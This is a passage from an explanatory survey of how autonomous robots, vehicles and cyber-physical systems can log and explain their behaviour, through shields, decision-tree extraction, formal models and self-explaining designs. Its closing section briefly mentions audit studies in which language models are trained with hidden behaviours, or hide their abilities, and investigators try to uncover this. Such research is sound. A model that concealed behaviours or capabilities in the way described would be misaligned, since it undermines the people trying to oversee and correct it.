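Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, propose that all robots and autonomous systems have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. The name may be confusing, because this kind of "black box" makes a machine's internal states available to investigators. Quoted in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*, Winfield warned that without an internal log it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened"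 in a serious accident. The same data could help a robot explain itself to its users.

In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes starting to write a software version of the recorder, which he says is conceptually a simple data logger. Choosing what to log is harder. A recorder that kept only video, speed and steering would have missed the changing labels in Tempe. If a single neural network turned camera input into braking commands, there might be no labels to store. Designers could still record the sensor inputs and keep a copy of the exact software version, so investigators could replay the event and test changes to it.

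### Whether the logged goal caused the action

A log can accurately record a goal that didn't cause the robot's action. Suppose the hospital robot has a planner that sets goals and a separate neural network that steers. The robot swerves, and its log for that moment reads "goal: avoid crowd". If the network steers from the camera image alone and swerved because of a reflection on the floor, the entry correctly records the planner's goal but is the wrong explanation for the swerve. The driving models that write out their reasons have the same problem, because their paths sometimes barely change when the text is changed.

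An engineer can test whether the goal made the robot swerve by restoring the recorded situation, changing only the goal, and running the robot again. If it no longer swerves, the goal mattered. If it still swerves, the goal was probably not the cause, although a second cause might have been enough to make it swerve on its own.

A BDI agent should pass this test for its choice of plan, since its software uses the goal to select the plan. But the trace ends at the actions in that plan. "Go to the kitchen" may start a neural network that steers the robot through a doorway. If the robot hits the door frame, the goal of getting coffee doesn't explain why. To explain the collision, an engineer would need to replay the approach with parts of the scene changed, or examine the steering network.

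## What is gained when opaque perception feeds readable decision rules?

Neural networks are good at recognising what is in a camera image, but engineers find it much easier to check written rules about what to do next. Many autonomous systems therefore use both. In the braking car, for example, a written rule applies the brakes when a neural detector's score for a pedestrian in the path is above 0.5.

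An engineer can verify the rule by proving that the car brakes for every detector score above 0.5, and an investigator can use it to explain a particular stop. But both the proof and the explanation start from the score, so neither covers how the detector produced it.

### Rules above a neural detector

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *Explaining Explaining*, describe a simulated ground vehicle and drone that search a flat for a person's lost keys. Machine-learned tools recognise objects and move the robots, while a symbolic layer interprets what the robots perceive and chooses plans. Before searching, the ground vehicle needs the object's type, its appearance and where the owner last saw it. It has only the type, a set of keys, so it asks for the rest. Panels on the screen show each step of this reasoning in English.

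The panels leave out the machine-learned parts. Nirenburg and colleagues argue that users don't need those explained, since nobody would ask a robot exactly how it extends its arm. That is reasonable as long as the robots find the keys, but if the vehicle drove past keys in plain sight, the panels could show only that it hadn't recognised any, and the owner would want to know why. The records from the Tempe crash likewise showed the software's labels but not the reasons for them.

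### A safety rule that can overrule a learned policy

A symbolic decision-maker needs rules for everything the robot does, whereas a shield needs rules only for safety and leaves the remaining choices to a learned policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. It can come before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the policy and replace the chosen action only if it is unsafe. In both cases, the shield treats the policy as a black box, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out.

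To build a shield, engineers supply a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. A program then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any action that leads out of these states. The program has to plan ahead because an action can make later harm unavoidable, as when a car heading for a cliff brakes too late. The safety guarantee holds only if the model allows for everything the real environment can do.

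Some later shields use probabilities instead. They calculate the risk of taking action a in state s over the next h steps as

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the probability of a violation in the remaining steps if the system then acts as safely as it can. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested limits of 1% and 0.1% in a simulated world where agents could slip into lava. The shielded agents had few accidents during training, while the unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout.

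A shield can guarantee safety without being readable. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that most shields are large tables of the actions allowed in each state, with no reasons attached. They add decision trees at two levels and a third tree that shows consequences. In their example, an agent is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and a user asks why the agent may not keep its speed:

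- The first tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that only some actions are safe, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
- The second shows that braking is the only safe action at distances under 5 metres.
- The third shows that the agent would otherwise reach position 5, and that even if it braked there, it would hit the obstacle within two steps.

This explains well why the shield blocked the action, but not why the policy selected keeping its speed. When all actions are safe, the shield allows all of them and doesn't affect which one the policy selects. As in gated classifiers, the readable part of a shielded system decides only some cases.

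### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

A designer can also remove the network from the decisions altogether. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to replace a neural network. TREPAN had already trained trees to imitate networks in the 1990s, but when a tree acts as a controller, its mistakes affect what it encounters next. If it steers slightly off course, it reaches states that the network never visited, so it has no examples of what to do there.

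VIPER needs the network's action in any state, and also Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the network. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the task several times, and record each state it reaches and the action it takes there.
2. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the future reward if the network chooses the action and min Q(s, a) is the future reward after the worst possible action.
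3. Draw a sample of the recorded states, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Run the tree instead of the network, record the states it reaches, and label each one with the action the network would have taken.
5. Add these states to the earlier ones and repeat from step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that did best in validation.

Suppose a hospital robot can expect a future reward of 10 both in a corridor and at the top of a staircase. The worst action in the corridor wastes a little time and reduces the reward to 9. The worst action at the staircase sends the robot down the stairs and reduces the reward to 0. The weights are the drops in reward, 1 and 10, so the staircase is ten times as likely to be sampled, and the tree is more likely to choose the right action there.

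Bastani and colleagues invented a task in which one policy differs from the best policy in a single state but earns no reward, while another differs from it almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum. A tree's output fidelity, which only counts mistakes, therefore doesn't reliably show how good a controller it is. VIPER's weighting of mistakes also keeps trees small. In the Atari game Pong, the smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with an older method that counted all mistakes equally.

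### What Bastani and colleagues proved

The most complete proof was for a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a screen and the player loses if it gets past the paddle at the bottom. According to a poster by Bastani and colleagues, the network had 600 neurons and the tree that replaced it had 31 nodes. Both played perfectly in tests.

The ball's movement and the tree's choices both follow linear formulas within each region of the game, so the researchers could write the whole game as one logical formula. They then used Z3, a program that solves such formulas, to look for a starting position from which the tree would lose. Z3 found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the tree never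 loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed stays within set limits. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem.

The original network didn't lose from that starting position, though the researchers couldn't tell whether it had other flaws. The tree would have been wrong about this case as an explanation of the network. Once the tree was in control, its flaw was a real flaw in the system, and the researchers could find and repair it.

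Their other proofs were more limited. Using a linear approximation of the physics, they proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart for the first ten time steps. For Atari Pong, they had no equations for the game, so they measured only how much the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. The same measurement on a neural network took the solver Reluplex between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states, and it hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

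But a tree that a computer can check may be far too large for a person to read. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes. The tree earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

Some researchers verify a decision tree distilled from a neural network but leave the network in control. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for targets. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including a 1% limit on the probability of a collision, which was 0.3%.

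These results don't automatically apply to the networks. In the worst case, every disagreement between the trees and the networks leads to a collision. With disagreements on 2.1% of steps and 200 steps per mission, this adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the upper bound on the collision probability. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound provides no guarantee. Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran 10,000 simulated missions with the networks and found a collision rate of 0.2%, which is reassuring but not a proof. The drones' chance of finding all the targets differed more, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. If the trees flew the drones, the results would apply directly, although they would still rely on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave.

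Training the tree directly avoids imitation altogether. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, developed SYMPOL, which improves a tree by reinforcement learning, in the same way as a network. These are the average rewards on four tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Tree copied from a network | Network |
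|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Pendulum (swinging it upright) | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| LavaGap (crossing lava on a grid) | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

SYMPOL's trees were also smaller, averaging about 50 nodes, compared with 292 for the copied trees. But the LunarLander result shows that a readable controller can still perform much worse than a network.

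Reading one of these trees revealed a fault that wasn't visible in the agent's score. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava, and it succeeded every time. Its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, which worked because the goal was always in the same corner. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents controlled by networks. After the researchers retrained it with random goal and lava positions, the new tree had rules that identified the goal and moved the agent toward it.

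### How far a tree can shrink

Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, present a tool that makes trees smaller while guaranteeing that they remain nearly optimal. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the tool returns a tree that satisfies

|V_tree − V_best| ≤ ε

When the task is to reach a goal, V_tree is the tree's probability of success from the starting state, and V_best is the highest probability any controller could achieve. In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. An earlier version of the tool needed 33 nodes to represent the best controller. Leaving out situations that this controller never reaches, along with similar reductions, cut the tree to 21 nodes. Accepting a loss of at most 0.001 cut it to five, with which the robot goes up to the top edge, then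 right to the border, then down.

With ε at 0.01, nearly half of the tool's benchmark problems needed a tree with only one node, so one fixed action was good enough everywhere. But the guarantee covers only the overall probability of success. If a situation arises once in 10,000 runs, a tolerance of 0.001 allows the tree to fail there every time. Investigators may need an explanation for such a rare case.

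Similar reductions are possible in large problems. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that shrank a tree by 90% in a problem with 1.5 million states and lost only 1% of the best possible performance. Both methods need a mathematical model of the environment, which engineers often don't have for a real street or hospital.

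Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, instead test each change by running the controller. They first copied ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 final branches. Most of the trees did about as well as their networks, but on two tasks with simulated walking or running robots, the trees earned only about half the networks' reward. On half-cheetah, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. VIPER's tree came much closer to its network, but that network was far weaker and the tree far larger.

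Pruning worked better on a spacecraft-landing task. Cutting the tree from 1,024 final branches to 32 reduced the average reward from 237 to 206, although the results varied widely between runs. Ringer and Tokic didn't test whether people could understand the smaller trees, and they acknowledge that the number of branches may be a poor measure of how easy a tree is to understand.

Trees can also be a poor fit for physical machines. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a readable tree that keeps a pendulum upright. The tree's output jumps between fixed values, whereas a network's would change smoothly, and the resulting vibration could wear out real hardware.

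### A correct rule and a false detection

The trees in these examples take structured inputs rather than raw pixels. VIPER's Atari Pong tree received the ball's position and speed, extracted from the screen by other software, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another tree that takes objects and their positions. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable because most proofs need a model of the environment in those terms anyway. That is a good argument when the goal is verification, but an accident investigator can't assume that the inputs were correct.

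When the braking car stops for a shadow, its rule shows that it braked because the detector reported a pedestrian. This explanation has perfect mechanism fidelity for the braking decision, but it doesn't explain why the detector reported a pedestrian on an empty road. An engineer has to examine the detector to find that out. Concept bottlenecks also leave the step from the image to the named concept unexplained.

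A missed detection is more dangerous. Suppose the detector gives one pedestrian in a thousand a score below 0.5. The car won't brake for that person, even though the proof that it brakes for every score above 0.5 is still valid.

Verifying the decision layer is therefore separate from explaining the whole behaviour. A shield stored as a huge table can guarantee safety without explaining its decisions. The reasons for a decision can be clear from a small tree even when nobody has the model needed to prove the tree safe. Readable rules still help locate faults. In the case of the braking car, an investigator can quickly establish that the rule worked and the detector failed.

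### One explainer for each component

Once an investigator has traced a fault to the detector, the detector's own behaviour still has to be explained. Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, proposes giving every component its own explainer and flight recorder. An interface passes the user's questions to the right explainers, so the user seems to be talking to a single system. It also tracks what the user already knows and leaves that out of the answers.

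Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why it didn't stop, and the car replies that another car was close behind and that it couldn't perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the manoeuvre and, after further questions, learns that the car prioritised avoiding other vehicles because its image-processing component hadn't recognised the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as a person.

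For this to work, each explanation has to link to the other components it depends on. If the rule component used information from the image component, the interface can send the next question to the image component. Each explainer can use whatever method suits its component, such as a trace of beliefs and goals for a component that works with plans. For the image component, Winikoff suggests rerunning it on the original image and on altered versions. This would be an outside explanation of one part within a combined explanation of the whole car.

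Deciding where to send a question can be difficult. The sensing component might rule out stopping because of the car behind and query the rule component about changing lanes. The rule component rejects that and passes the problem to a planner, which selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. All three contributed to the decision not to stop. Questions about why the car didn't do something else are harder still, because the recorders would have to store the options each component rejected, or the explainers would have to rerun the components to find them.

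*On Explanations for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence* (Nolle, Stahl and El-Mihoub), a paper from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), suggests merging the explanations instead. Every component would post its results and reasons to a blackboard, a shared database, and an explanation generator would combine the reasons into one account for the user. This could work for components in sequence, such as a detector followed by a rule, or in parallel, such as two classifiers that vote. The paper leaves open how an AI system's explanations should fit into those of a larger system that contains it and may call on it many times during a task.

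Both papers propose designs without testing them in a working system. Merging the explanations into a single fluent account could also make a guess about the detector sound as certain as a verified rule. Nolle and colleagues note that two post hoc tools can give conflicting explanations of the same model, but they don't say how the generator would choose between them. Winikoff's answers can include a level of confidence, so the braking car could report with certainty that its rule required it to stop, and with less confidence that a shadow caused the detection.

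## How can a cyber-physical system explain behaviour that depends on software and physics?

An engineer can record what the braking car's detector passes to its rule and replay it later, but in a cyber-physical system, many causes lie outside the software. Suppose a controller closes the inlet valve of a tank when the water reaches 90 cm, and the tank overflows at 100 cm. The water rises 2 cm a second while the valve is open, and the inflow falls steadily to zero as the valve closes. A new valve takes 4 seconds to close, so the water rises another 4 cm to 94 cm. After years of wear, the valve takes 12 seconds to close, which would bring the water to 102 cm, so the tank overflows.

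The same program sends the command at the same water level in both cases, so no one can explain the overflow from the code alone. An explanation also needs a model of the plant, the physical equipment that the software controls. Here, the model must include the inflow, the height of the tank and the valve's closing time.

Real systems are harder to model. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, point out that the software often runs on several machines at once, and that the group can change, as when cars drive past each other or suppliers join an electrical grid. Many systems also adapt as they run. The German Research Foundation (DFG) adds that developers can't know every component and its environment in detail, and that real design specifications are incomplete.

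### The MAB-EX loop at a narrow passage

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposed a general design for systems that explain themselves while running. The design, called MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), adapts IBM's MAPE loop, in which a system monitors itself, analyses whether it should change, plans the change and executes it.

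An example is a driver-assistance system at roadworks that narrow the street. Approaching cars register by radio with an obstacle controller, which tells each driver to pass or stop. One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are on the opposite lane and the road ahead looks clear. The driver can't see that a car is already coming through from the other side and that an emergency vehicle has registered behind it, which are the reasons for the stop.

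| Step | What happens at the roadworks | Evidence about the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The system records the car's lane and the controller's reply | Outside: an input and an output |
| Analyse | It notices that a car on the clear lane has to stop, which may puzzle the driver | Outside: the same data |
| Build | It checks which cars are passing and which priority vehicles have registered | Inside: the controller's stored lists |
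| Explain | It turns the reasons into a sentence for the driver | None: this step uses a model of the recipient |

In other systems, the first two steps can also use inside data, such as a history of the controller's commands. The analysis can begin with a user's question or with an irregularity, such as unusual sensor readings or contradictory commands.

The build step needs an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions. Blumreiter and colleagues describe two kinds. One is a tree of possible reasons, like the one an expert used to explain the behaviour of underwater vehicles. Each reason has a condition that the program can check, such as whether a priority vehicle has registered. The tree covers only the reasons that people thought of in advance.

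The other kind consists of executable rules about who may, must or must not send which message. When the car registers, three rules become active. The default rule lets the car in, but another forbids entry while cars are passing the other way, and a third forbids it while a priority vehicle is waiting. Both conditions hold, so the controller refuses entry. Each rule has a sentence attached, and the system explains the refusal by joining the sentences for the two rules that forbade entry. Either reason was enough on its own, so a simple counterfactual test would have missed both, as it did with the soaked walker.

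The program can also use the rules to answer a follow-up question. If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the program searches back through earlier states until it finds the moment when the system registered the emergency vehicle. It could also run the rules forwards to predict when the driver will be able to pass. Blumreiter and colleagues note that the same rules can serve as the controller's actual code, in which case the explanation should have high mechanism fidelity. If the rules exist only in the explanation layer, someone has to check that they still match the controller.

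If an event is missing from the model, such as an emergency manoeuvre in freak weather, the system can't explain it at first. A learning component then updates the model, perhaps with help from an expert, so that the system can explain the event later.

The example is a sketch rather than a tested product. *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study* (Leue, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, compared the design with what users of a transport management system would need. Leue derived 77 requirements from the literature and 21 from user stories, and found that the requirements already built into MAB-EX didn't cover all the users' needs. A related paper, *Explaining Cyberphysical System Behavior with Digital Twins*, proposes adding an explanation structure to a digital twin, which is a software counterpart of the physical system. It derives that structure from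 models that engineers already have.

### Reasons taken from a timed automaton

Writing an explanation model by hand takes a lot of work, but engineers of safety-critical systems have often already written a formal model to verify the design. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) proposes extracting the reasons for the system's behaviour from that model.

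The explanations come from a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that measure how long the system has been in a state. A transition can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the system takes it, and an action that follows. A state can have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system stays there. The guards and invariants are therefore the possible reasons for the actions.

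Their example controls a self-driving car at a crossing. The car starts far away, then checks the crossing, prepares its manoeuvre and finally drives across. Each car has a priority that grows as it waits. Schwammberger and Klös turn the automaton into an explanation for a passenger in five stages:

1. Link every action to its guards and invariants by searching backwards through the automaton.
2. Remove actions that have nothing to do with the question, such as updates to internal counters.
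3. Remove what this kind of reader doesn't need. A passenger keeps the reasons for starting and aborting the manoeuvre, but loses those for broadcasting the car's priority.
4. Add meaning that the automaton lacks. The condition that another car's priority is higher by at least s becomes "emergency vehicles have the right of way".
5. Adjust the result to the individual passenger while the system is in use.

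Only the fourth stage clearly needs a person, though traffic rules written in a formal language might supply some of the meaning. An engineer would skip some of the removals.

Suppose the car has priority 5, s is 10, and another car arrives with priority 7. If the first car is still checking the crossing, it gives way because 7 is higher than 5. If it is already preparing to cross, it continues, because only a priority of 15 or more can stop it. The effect of the arrival depends on the first car's state at the time, so a good explanation has to include that state. Schwammberger and Klös leave open whether their explanation model should also store a history of states.

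The method requires a complete and correct system model. If behaviour is missing from the automaton, the explanation will be partial, and if the automaton is wrong, the explanation will probably be wrong too. Schwammberger and Klös suggest that a faulty explanation could help engineers find the fault in the model. The automaton treats "path collision" as a simple yes or no, so the method can't explain a false reading from the car's sensors. Schwammberger and Klös describe the process but don't implement it.

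### Keeping a wind turbine's explanation up to date

Engineers can model the software and the physical system in the same language. *Analyzing a wind turbine system*, for example, translates both the controller and the physical components of an industrial turbine prototype into timed automata. But a fixed model becomes less accurate as parts wear and conditions change.

TUHH's *Online Model Checking*, from Hamburg University of Technology, describes a way to correct the model while the system runs. A model checker is a program that searches all the behaviour a model allows for violations of a requirement. The online version works in a cycle:

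1. Simulate the model alongside the real system.
2. After a set interval, compare the simulation with sensor data and correct its state, or the model itself.
3. Check that the corrected model meets the requirements from now until a little after the next check is due.
4. Raise an alarm if it doesn't, and otherwise repeat.

If each check covers the next 15 seconds and a new one finishes every 10, the guarantees overlap by 5 seconds, which leaves time to react if a check fails. The model only has to be accurate for the short period each check covers. However, a model checker has no guaranteed running time, so one application described in TUHH's *online model checking* stops the checker at a time limit and bases its decision on whatever results the checker has produced.

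*Executable Explanations of Control Software for Wind Turbines* (2024), from the CAUSE research group on self-explaining systems, summarises a talk by Sibylle Schupp. Schupp proposed using online model checking to reduce a turbine controller to a simpler model that people can run. A turbine's software adjusts the blade angle, which changes the turbine's speed, and that speed becomes the software's next input. The simpler model has to preserve this feedback while leaving out other details. An engineer could then run it to find out how an output, such as the blade angle, would change in stronger wind.

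An executable explanation can therefore answer questions that nobody wrote an answer to in advance. It also has to stay accurate. CAUSE's *Executable Explanations of Control Software* aims for explanations that detect when they are outdated and adapt. It plans methods for repairing timed automata automatically and for deciding whether to accept a new explanation. These are research aims, and neither description gives test results.

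### When the turbine disobeys the wind park

A more developed method from the same programme covers explanations from one machine to another. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) describes a wind park that orders a turbine to operate normally. The turbine starts adjusting its blades instead because the wind is too strong. The park's model of the turbine has only three states (shutdown, reduced speed and normal operation), so it can't account for the blade adjustment.

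The method combines the park's model of the turbine, M_A, with the turbine's own model, M_E, and three sets of assumptions. Γ_A contains the park's orders, Γ_C links those orders to the expected behaviour, and Γ_E contains what only the turbine knows, such as the wind speed and its own safety rules. A solver checks whether all of these can be true together over k steps:

M_A ∧ M_E ∧ Γ_A ∧ Γ_C ∧ Γ_E

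If they can, the park has nothing to be puzzled about. If they can't, the solver returns a set of statements that conflict. The program removes the turbine's conflicting assumption with the highest weight and checks again, until the conflict disappears. The removed assumptions are the explanation, which in this case is that the wind speed exceeded the threshold. (The threshold in the paper is 100 metres per second, far above the wind in which real turbines operate.)

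The weights matter because removing the safety rule about strong wind would also resolve the conflict. Designers therefore decide in advance whether the turbine's explanation will cite the weather or the safety rule. The paper's results are slightly inconsistent for this case, since the printed conflict includes the safety rule but omits the wind speed that the program then removes.

Alkhiyami and colleagues report that the method found correct explanations in all their simulated cases, but the time it needed rose quickly as the turbine's model became more detailed:

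| States in the turbine's model | Steps (k) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.22 seconds |
| 17 | 14 | 2.42 seconds |
| 24 | 21 | 33.38 seconds |
| 31 | 28 | 71.52 seconds |

Adding more machines increased computing time much less. In a second example, a traffic controller orders a row of cars to proceed, but one stops for a pedestrian. Computing an explanation took 0.07 seconds with one car and 0.60 seconds with ten. Alkhiyami and colleagues still consider it infeasible to solve these problems in real time, and plan to store explanations for expected situations in advance.

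### Components that nobody can open

All of these methods need a model of the component, which an owner who bought the valve controller from a supplier may not have. An outside explainer can instead learn a rule from recorded signals. Suppose the tank's owner installs a flow meter and a level sensor, and records the inflow 5 seconds after the water level passes 90 cm.

| Recording | Inflow after 5 seconds | Result |
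|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm per second | Water stops at 94 cm |
| 2 | 0.75 cm per second | Water stops at 98 cm |
| 3 | 1.09 cm per second | Tank overflows |
| 4 | 1.17 cm per second | Tank overflows |

A learning program could start from a template: if the inflow is still above c after 5 seconds, the tank overflows within the next 5. Any c between 0.75 and 1.09 fits the recordings, so the program might choose the midpoint, 0.92. In signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on signals over time, the rule is

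G[(x crosses 90 ∧ F_[5,5] v > 0.92) → F_[5,10] x ≥ 100]

Here x is the water level and v is the inflow. G means "at all times", and F_[a,b] means "at some moment between a and b seconds later".

The rule is easy to read and gives a few seconds' warning. With the figures in this example, the true limit is 1, so the rule will sometimes predict an overflow that doesn't happen. More recordings would bring the rule closer to that limit, but they wouldn't show why the inflow stayed high. If a new valve received its command 4 seconds late, the inflow after 5 seconds would be 1.5 cm per second and the tank would overflow, as the rule predicts. To distinguish a worn valve from a slow network, the owner would need to know when the command arrived, which is inside evidence.

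In *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues propose learning from sensor data on a larger scale. In their hospital example, a robot and a nurse both need the same medical kit. Sensors record their positions, the robot's speed and battery charge, and the nurse's fatigue. A separate model learns to predict who will reach the kit first and shows how much each factor contributed. The nurse can then decide whether to compete for the kit or do something else.

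Bersani and colleagues require each individual explanation to be a sum of the factors' effects. But in one of their examples, the robot's speed reduces the nurse's chances only at certain locations and charge levels, and a sum doesn't show such conditions directly. The factors may also be correlated with the outcome without causing it.

Experiments in simulation can test causes more directly. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) looks for the smallest sets of obstacles that are sufficient for a failure. If a robot gets stuck in a room with ten boxes, the explanation might be the two that together block the doorway. The paper offers one algorithm that favours accuracy and another that favours speed, and neither depends on a particular type of system. Engineers can use the results to locate dangerous areas and create new examples of rare failures. But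 a sufficient set, like ReX's patches of pixels, doesn't show what would prevent the failure, because other boxes might block the robot if those two were removed. The paper leaves that question for later work.

Outside explanations also suit old industrial equipment, which may stay in use for decades and be unable to explain itself. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest installing dedicated explainers that observe such machines, and list this as an open challenge. Because the explainer can be a separate system, the old controller needs no new software.

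A learned explainer may itself be opaque. Beyer and colleagues describe a prototype by Ziesche and colleagues that uses a neural network to detect unusual behaviour in a model car and match it to one of a list of known causes. The prototype can quickly report a likely cause, but only one it was trained on.

### Plans that mix decisions with continuous motion

Plans are also harder to explain when they involve physical quantities. A delivery robot's planner chooses discrete actions, such as taking a lift, while the robot's position and battery charge change continuously. Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025; online 2026), addresses plans of this kind. "Hybrid" here is the control engineer's term for systems that combine discrete and continuous change.

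Sarwar explains plans of this kind by planning again with the user's suggestion, the same method used for the nurse's question about the hospital robot. The thesis covers eight types of question, including why an action doesn't happen before a certain time and whether a shorter plan exists.

If the planner finds no plan for a problem with continuous quantities, one may still exist. Planning problems of this kind are undecidable in general, so no program can always determine whether a plan exists. Sarwar therefore uses a separate analysis that can prove there is no plan within a set bound.

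Suppose a robot has to travel 90 metres in 60 seconds at no more than 1 metre per second, and must keep at least 20% of its charge. The trip is impossible because the distance, deadline and speed limit can't all hold. Dropping any one of these three would make it possible, and the charge requirement isn't part of the conflict. A minimal group of conflicting conditions like this is called an irreducible infeasible set. Sarwar uses these sets to find which of a user's mistaken beliefs to correct, such as a belief that the robot can travel at 2 metres per second.

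The method in Sarwar's thesis also breaks impossible tasks into stages by finding the waypoints that all possible routes share, such as a fire door followed by a lift. If the robot can reach the door but not the lift, the user knows where to look for the problem. The test problems, all mathematical models, include a warehouse, a water-level monitor and a planetary lander. These explanations depend on the model's physics being accurate, so they would be wrong about a robot whose worn motor could no longer reach the modelled speed.

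### How far self-explaining systems have come

Beyer and colleagues searched four databases in April 2025 for work on self-explanation published since 2000. They found 507 studies and kept 105. Only 56 of these defined explainability, even implicitly, so the review defines self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. Of the 105 studies, 24 met this definition. The reviewers excluded methods based on LIME or SHAP because, in their view, a ranking of features isn't yet an explanation.

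They also propose six levels, modelled on the levels of autonomy for vehicles. Each level includes the abilities of those below it.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no explanation |
| 1 | Has an explanation that someone can access while it runs |
| 2 | Recognises when its behaviour needs explaining, and explains it unprompted |
| 3 | Tailors explanations to different groups, such as users and developers |
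| 4 | Adapts explanations to individual needs and gives more detail on request |
| 5 | Explains all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone concerned |

No working system in the review is above level 2. The reviewers label 11 of the 24 studies as concepts or theories, 8 as architectures, and only 4 as technologies or use cases. Houze and colleagues built one of the level 2 systems, a proof-of-concept smart home. Each device has its own small explainer, and a central component, Spotlight, combines information from these explainers into an answer, much as Winikoff proposed for cars.

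MAB-EX is among the most ambitious concepts, but the review places its vision at level 4 in the text and level 3 in the table of studies. The turbine explainer of Alkhiyami and colleagues came after the review's search. It detects a mismatch and gives a reason without being asked, which fits level 2, at least in simulation.

The levels measure how independently a system explains itself and how well it adapts to its audience, but they don't measure either kind of fidelity. For example, one level 1 system in the review is a language model that classifies web addresses as safe or fraudulent and justifies each verdict in up to 40 words. The justification may have little to do with how the model reached the verdict. A system could reach a higher level by producing explanations that are better timed and better tailored but no more accurate.

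Beyer and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate self-explanations either. Researchers choose measures to suit their own projects, which makes the results hard to compare. None of the self-explaining systems had been tested for robustness, for example by checking whether a small change in a sensor reading would produce a completely different explanation. This is a serious omission for machines that depend on noisy sensors and ageing parts.

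## Which kind of explanation proves more faithful in direct comparisons?

Neither kind has done better in every comparison. When researchers train a language model to have a hidden behaviour and ask an investigator to find it, outside tools have usually worked best. But most of these tests measure whether the investigator can find out what the model does. Inside tools have been more useful in some cases where the question was why the model did it, or whether it was hiding its abilities.

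### What each test of fidelity measures

High output fidelity can be misleading when one kind of output is rare. Suppose a self-driving car brakes in 40 of 1,000 recorded scenes. A surrogate that never brakes agrees with the car in the other 960, so its output fidelity is 96%, yet it explains none of the braking. A second surrogate that brakes in 30 of the 40 braking scenes, and in 30 others where the car drove on, also scores 96%.

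| Surrogate | Agreement when the car brakes | Agreement when it doesn't | Output fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 0 of 40 | 960 of 960 | 96% |
| Brakes in 60 scenes | 30 of 40 | 930 of 960 | 96% |

Reporting the two kinds of scene separately reveals the difference, as does averaging their rates of agreement, which gives 50% for the first surrogate and 86% for the second.

Insertion and deletion tests, like those used to compare ReX with other tools, also measure only outputs, so they couldn't distinguish the two lenders' programs.

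Another test, used by Karvonen and colleagues, is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do after its input changes. This checks causes in the input, but it still compares outputs.

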